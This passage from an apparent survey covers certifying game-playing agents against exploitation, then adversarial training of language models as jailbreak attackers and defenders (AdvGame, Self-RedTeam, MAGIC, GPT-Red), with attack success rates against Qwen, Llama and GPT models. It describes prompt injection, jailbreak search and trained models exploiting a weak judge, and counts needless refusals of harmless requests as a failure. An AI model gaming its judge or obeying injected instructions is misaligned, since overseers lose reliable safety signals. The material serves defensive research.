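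With more than two players, holding each opponent to its old value isn't enough, because a change by one player can also shift payoffs between the others. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, give a bound that a program can check after each search. Let the gap be the most that any one player can gain by deviating alone. The search raises it by at most

$$A+\Theta+\sum_qM_q+\varepsilon,$$

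where $A$ is the payoff that the blueprint left unclaimed in the subgame, $\Theta$ limits how far the players' total payoff can change, $M_q$ is what opponent $q$ could gain beyond its old values, and $\varepsilon$ is the solver's error. In three-player Kuhn poker, 80% of unchecked searches raised the gap by more than a small tolerance, and 29% did so even with the standard safety method for two players. A program that kept the blueprint whenever the bound was too high made no harmful change. With six players, the check took 27 seconds and the search 170 minutes. The bound doesn't cover opponents who act together.

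| Route | Strategy it bounds | What it requires of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | Any frozen strategy | Known rules and chances; few enough situations to go through |
| Certificate | Strategies for the explored part, with any play elsewhere | Valid payoff bounds; little at stake in unexplored parts that an opponent can reach |
| CFR | The solver's average strategy | Two players, zero-sum; an entry for every decision point |
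| Abstraction | A strategy from the simplified game | A proven limit on the difference between the two games |
| Safe subgame solving | The refined blueprint, relative to the original | Two players, zero-sum; blueprint values for every hidden situation at the start of the subgame |

### Certifying a league-trained agent

In principle, a certificate can cover a league-trained agent. The evaluator freezes the agent, assigns $\alpha$ to every unexplored endpoint and computes the opponent's best response inside the pseudogame. If the agent plays each seat half the time, the game's value is 0, so the certificate doesn't need a strategy for the other side. Choosing what to explore is harder, and Zhang and Sandholm leave open how to find the smallest pseudogame that certifies a given strategy.

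StarCraft is far beyond this method as it stands. Even if the agent never randomised and its opponent had only two options at each of 100 decisions, there would be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, lines of play. Leaving out a single line would leave no useful guarantee, because the opponent could follow that line every time, and a line that hasn't been played to the end must be counted as a loss for the agent. Real StarCraft games are far longer and offer far more options at each step.

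A feasible certificate would therefore need proofs about unfinished games, for example that a player with a certain advantage can't lose. AlphaStar's value network estimates its chances of winning, but an estimate is not a bound, as KataGo's overconfidence during the cyclic attack shows. Evaluators could more realistically certify a small part of the game, such as a fight between a few units. This would bound the agent's exploitability in that fight but not over a whole match.

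Dividing the work between learning and proof already succeeds in games small enough to check. In tests on an inspection game, CAP-DO accepted a result built on its trained model's proposals only if exact best responses showed a duality gap of at most 5% of the payoff scale. With 9,880 policies per player, 90.7% of runs passed within three rounds of additions and all of them within ten. Without this check, the weaker of two models left a gap above 50% in the worst 5% of cases in a smaller version of the game. The check needs best responses for both players, because with the same model, a test that computed only one had a false-acceptance rate of 36%.

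Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, apply the same division to an agent that tries to profit from its opponent's mistakes. The agent learns a model of the opponent, computes a response, and plays it only if an exact best-response calculation shows that its exploitability is within a set limit. If the model is wrong, the agent may win less, but its exploitability stays within the limit. In Leduc poker, the agent's exploitability was 0.15, while a method that used the same model without this check reached 2.04, about 14 times the limit. The guarantee holds only if the agent plays the certified strategy unchanged, so a developer who later added search or removed unlikely moves would have to repeat the calculation.

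Besides the strategy under test, a league could supply guidance for the proof search. Exploring promising moves first keeps proofs short in perfect-information games, and main agents and exploiters are good sources of such moves for both sides. This could save much of the effort of finding a certificate, but it can't shrink the smallest certificate. If StarCraft resembles repeated matching pennies, where players must stay unpredictable while their opponents learn a great deal, even perfect guidance would leave almost the whole game tree to check.

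The arrangement also needs a fallback strategy for when a candidate fails. Li and Huang's agent reverts to a precomputed equilibrium strategy, and CAP-DO can use a full-game solver where one is available. Developers of a StarCraft agent have neither a precomputed equilibrium nor a full-game solver.

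## What a guarantee inside a game says about safety outside it

A proof that an agent is unexploitable, however tight its bound, covers only the game as specified. The developer first has to define who plays, what each player can see and do, what each outcome is worth, and how the simulator turns moves into results. The proof then holds against every opponent who stays within that definition, but real opponents may act outside it.

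### Five premises and how each can fail

Suppose a robot guards a building with two doors. Each night an intruder tries one door and the robot watches one. The robot scores 1 if it catches the intruder and 0 if it doesn't. A robot that picks its door by tossing a fair coin catches half of all intruders, whatever they do. No strategy can guarantee a higher catch rate, so the robot is unexploitable. In every row of this table, the robot is still unexploitable in the game, but the building is unsafe.

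| Premise | In the game | In the building | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | One intruder | Two intruders, who take a door each | One gets in every night |
| Actions | Two doors | Two doors and a window | The robot catches nobody at the window |
| Information | The intruder can't see where the robot is | The intruder can see it through the glass | The robot catches nobody |
| Payoffs | Only catching the intruder counts | The robot can also injure passers-by | Injuries leave its score unchanged |
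| Dynamics | The robot always works | Its battery fails one night in five | It catches 40% of intruders |

Small errors in the dynamics have a limited effect, because the $Hc$ bound for a network that imitates a mixture also holds for a simulator whose probabilities are off by at most $c$ at each of $H$ steps. This bound doesn't cover a missing action or leaked information, which an opponent can exploit every time. A poker strategy that is nearly unexploitable only against opponents who stick to certain bet sizes has missing actions, as does the robot that ignores the window.

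Leaving harm out of the payoff can also make harm more likely, because training favors whatever raises the score. If the quickest way to a door is through a crowd, a robot that loses no points for injuring people will learn to go that way.

### An average that hides a rare catastrophe

Including harm in the payoff helps only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the robot can also race to the other door when it hears a noise there. It then catches 4% of the intruders it would have missed, but on one night in 10,000 it runs someone over and kills them. The developers score such a night as −1, the lowest score they allow. Against any intruder, the racing robot averages

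$$0.9999\times0.52+0.0001\times(-1)\approx0.5198,$$

while the careful robot averages 0.5. Every unexploitable strategy now includes racing, and the careful robot has an exploitability of about 0.02. A thousand racing robots would kill someone every ten nights on average, yet a test of one robot over 1,000 nights would have a 90% chance of showing no deaths at all.

The careful robot scores better only if the developers score a death at about −200 or lower. They can't derive the right number from any theorem about average payoffs. Even with the right number, a small exploitability still allows rare disasters. If payoffs run from −1 to 1, an exploitability of 0.01 allows an opponent to turn the best outcome into the worst in one game out of 200.

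### A game between two language models

The closest current use of these ideas in AI safety is training language models as attacker and defender. The attacker writes jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to draw out answers the defender should not give, and the defender learns to resist them. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train the attacker and defender as separate models at the same time, using a method they call AdvGame.

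Each round starts with a request that a public dataset labels harmful or harmless. The attacker receives the request and its label and rewrites the request, and the defender receives only the new version. The defender should answer a harmless request helpfully and respond to a harmful one with safe, related information. A third language model, the judge, checks that the rewritten request keeps its original meaning, then picks the better answer from each pair.

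In a zero-sum version, the attacker would gain whenever the defender did badly. Paulus and colleagues point out that the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good way to deflect a harmful request. They therefore reward the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. This makes the game non-zero-sum, so the minimax theorem no longer applies, and any protection has to come from the defender answering each prompt well. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) has no opposing players. One model answers, a second gives it feedback, and the attack prompts come from existing datasets.

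Both players in AdvGame pay a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as in regularised self-play. Paulus and colleagues show that the idealised game has a unique equilibrium. Suppose the judge prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $p$. Their derivation implies that the equilibrium defender $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

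where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. They set $\beta=0.1$, so the judge's odds are raised to the tenth power. If the judge prefers a safe answer to a harmful one nine times in ten, the odds of the harmful answer shrink by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If it wrongly prefers the harmful answer six times in ten, those odds grow 58-fold.

The formula depends on assumptions that the trained models don't meet. It assumes the judge's preferences fit a single scale like Elo's, although a second version of the method drops this condition. It also treats each policy as a table with separate entries for every prompt. Most importantly, the equilibrium defender's response can depend on the original request, which the real defender isn't given. If the attacker can turn a harmful and a harmless request into the same prompt, the equilibrium defender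 deflects the harmful one and helps with the harmless one, but the real defender has to treat them alike. Its best answer depends on how often the attacker uses that prompt for each request, whereas the derivation solves the defender's problem without reference to the attacker.

The derivation doesn't show that training reaches this equilibrium. In the second version, each player should train against the other's equilibrium policy. Nobody has that policy, so Paulus and colleagues substitute an average of the current models as their "best guess".

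### Theorems about safe answers at equilibrium

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduce Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. The proof assumes that a reward model gives −1 to every unsafe answer and zero or more to every safe one, including a plain refusal.

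The proof is by contradiction. A defender that always refuses scores at least 0, so the equilibrium defender must also score at least 0. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer from it, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold its score to −1.

This argument treats the answer to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their answers. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theorem then guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the attacker always sends prompt A, to which the best answer is a refusal worth 0 to the defender. If the attacker sent prompt B instead, the defender would give a helpful answer worth 0.5 in 90% of cases and an unsafe one worth −1 in 10%, for an average of 0.35. The attacker would lose by switching to B, and the defender gains nothing by improving answers it never has to give. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium,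 even though one in ten answers to B would be unsafe.

Wen and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the defender to best-respond to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They prove that if every prompt has a safe answer available, such as a refusal, this defender gives only safe answers. The proof does not involve the attacker. It amounts to the observation that a defender that always gives the highest-scoring answer never gives one that scores as unsafe when a safe one exists.

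An ordinary language model can't meet this condition exactly. Unless the developer excludes unlikely words, the model gives every possible string of text some probability, including the unsafe ones.

"Safe" in this theorem also means only that the reward is zero or more. In training, Wen and colleagues use the sum of two rewards, one for harmless answers and one for refusing or answering when appropriate. If each reward is either $1$ or $-1$, an unsafe answer to a harmless request scores $-1+1=0$, the same as a needless refusal, so both count as safe. A defender that found the best answer would avoid both, but one that falls short could give either and still count as safe.

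### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, but when results between their attacker and defender levelled off, they took this as a sign that the game had reached one. That interpretation is easy to check, because under their theorem no prompt should draw an unsafe answer from a defender at equilibrium.

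The trained defenders fail this check. Wen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's language model, with five outside attack methods. The attacks succeeded in 11% to 55% of cases after training, down from 44% to 75% before. A different judge scored these tests, so disagreement between judges may explain some of the successes. An attacker that could talk to the model over several turns and try ten strategies per request succeeded for 85% of harmful requests after training, down from 95% before.

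Liu and colleagues report that their defender's answers were harmless in nearly 100% of training games. Attacks over several turns still succeeded against their Qwen models 62% to 80% of the time, down from a range of 76% to 88%. Their game consists of one prompt and one answer, so it leaves out conversations that build up to a harmful request.

*DACE* (2026) attributes the failure to reach *MAGIC*'s equilibrium to the attacker settling on a few kinds of attack and the defender forgetting how to resist earlier ones during training. Both problems are familiar from self-play in games, and the remedy is similar. *DACE* rewards the attacker for variety and keeps old attacks for the defender to practise on.

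The measured gains from AdvGame are large despite the missing convergence result. Paulus and colleagues attacked their trained defenders with three established methods that adapt to the target model. Two produce readable prompts, and the third uses the model's weights to search for strings that are often unreadable. They also tested their own trained attacker, with ten attempts per request. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

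| Defender | First readable attack | Second readable attack | String search | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

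AdvGame does far better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks but no better, on the whole, against attacks found by string search. A penalty for diverging from the reference model kept the attacker's text close to readable during training, so the defender had little practice against unreadable strings. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left such strings out because a separate filter can catch them.

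The results on Llama, Meta's language model, were more mixed. Jailbreaks from one public collection still succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 49% before training. The defender also answered fewer harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, with the share falling from 99% to 70%. For Qwen, that share fell only from 100% to 94%.

The game itself may account for only a small part of the defender's improvement. On a set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time against the original Qwen model and 8.5% of the time against AdvGame's defender. When the researchers stopped training the attacker to get better at jailbreaks, the success rate was 16.6%, so most of the gain remained. When they generated the training games with the latest models instead of a moving average of their weights, the success rate was 49.5%.

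OpenAI has used a population of defenders at a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the web pages, emails or files that an AI agent reads. The attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against one defender, but learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses when it trained against many. OpenAI then used the attacker's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios held out from training, the attacker succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6.

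That is strong evidence of improvement, although GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself might do better, as new attackers did against the defended Go programs. GPT-Red's game also limits the attacker to changing a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files, and gives no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. This keeps training realistic, but it doesn't reward the attacker for exploring what someone could do by controlling two sources at once. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

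A low success rate can also reflect the choice of attacks. According to Paulus and colleagues, several attacks had near-zero success rates against SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection. *SecPO* (2026) reports that the strongest of three adaptive attacks succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 13.3% against its own model. Like the near-zero rates, the 13.3% is a lower bound, because an untested attack could succeed more often.

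### Whether the judge is secure

Even a defender at the exact equilibrium would be only as safe as the judge's decisions. The judge is usually another language model, and it reads text from models trained to get favourable decisions. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains attackers and defenders for agents that use tools, relies on a single reward model to judge both safety and usefulness, so an error in that model can affect both.

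Paulus and colleagues found signs that their models can exploit a weak judge. When the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs, the rewards looked better, but attacks on the disguised requests succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for pairwise judging. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which they think may mean the models were exploiting its mistakes. Their main version uses pairwise comparisons and a larger judge, which makes this harder but doesn't prove it impossible.

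Liu and colleagues argue that their gains are not just a product of the judge used in training. Safety improved when they trained with one judge and tested with another, when separate judges scored the adaptive attacks, and on benchmarks with predefined labels. This is good evidence that the defender learned more than the quirks of one judge. It doesn't show that the judge can withstand an attack, because different judges may make the same mistakes. A direct test would freeze the judge and train a model to write harmful answers that the judge accepts as safe, with people checking the results.

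In part of GPT-Red's training, a program rather than a language model checks whether the defender broke a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN. That makes the payoff much harder to manipulate, but few harms are so easy to define. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues score how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible, which requires judging its content.
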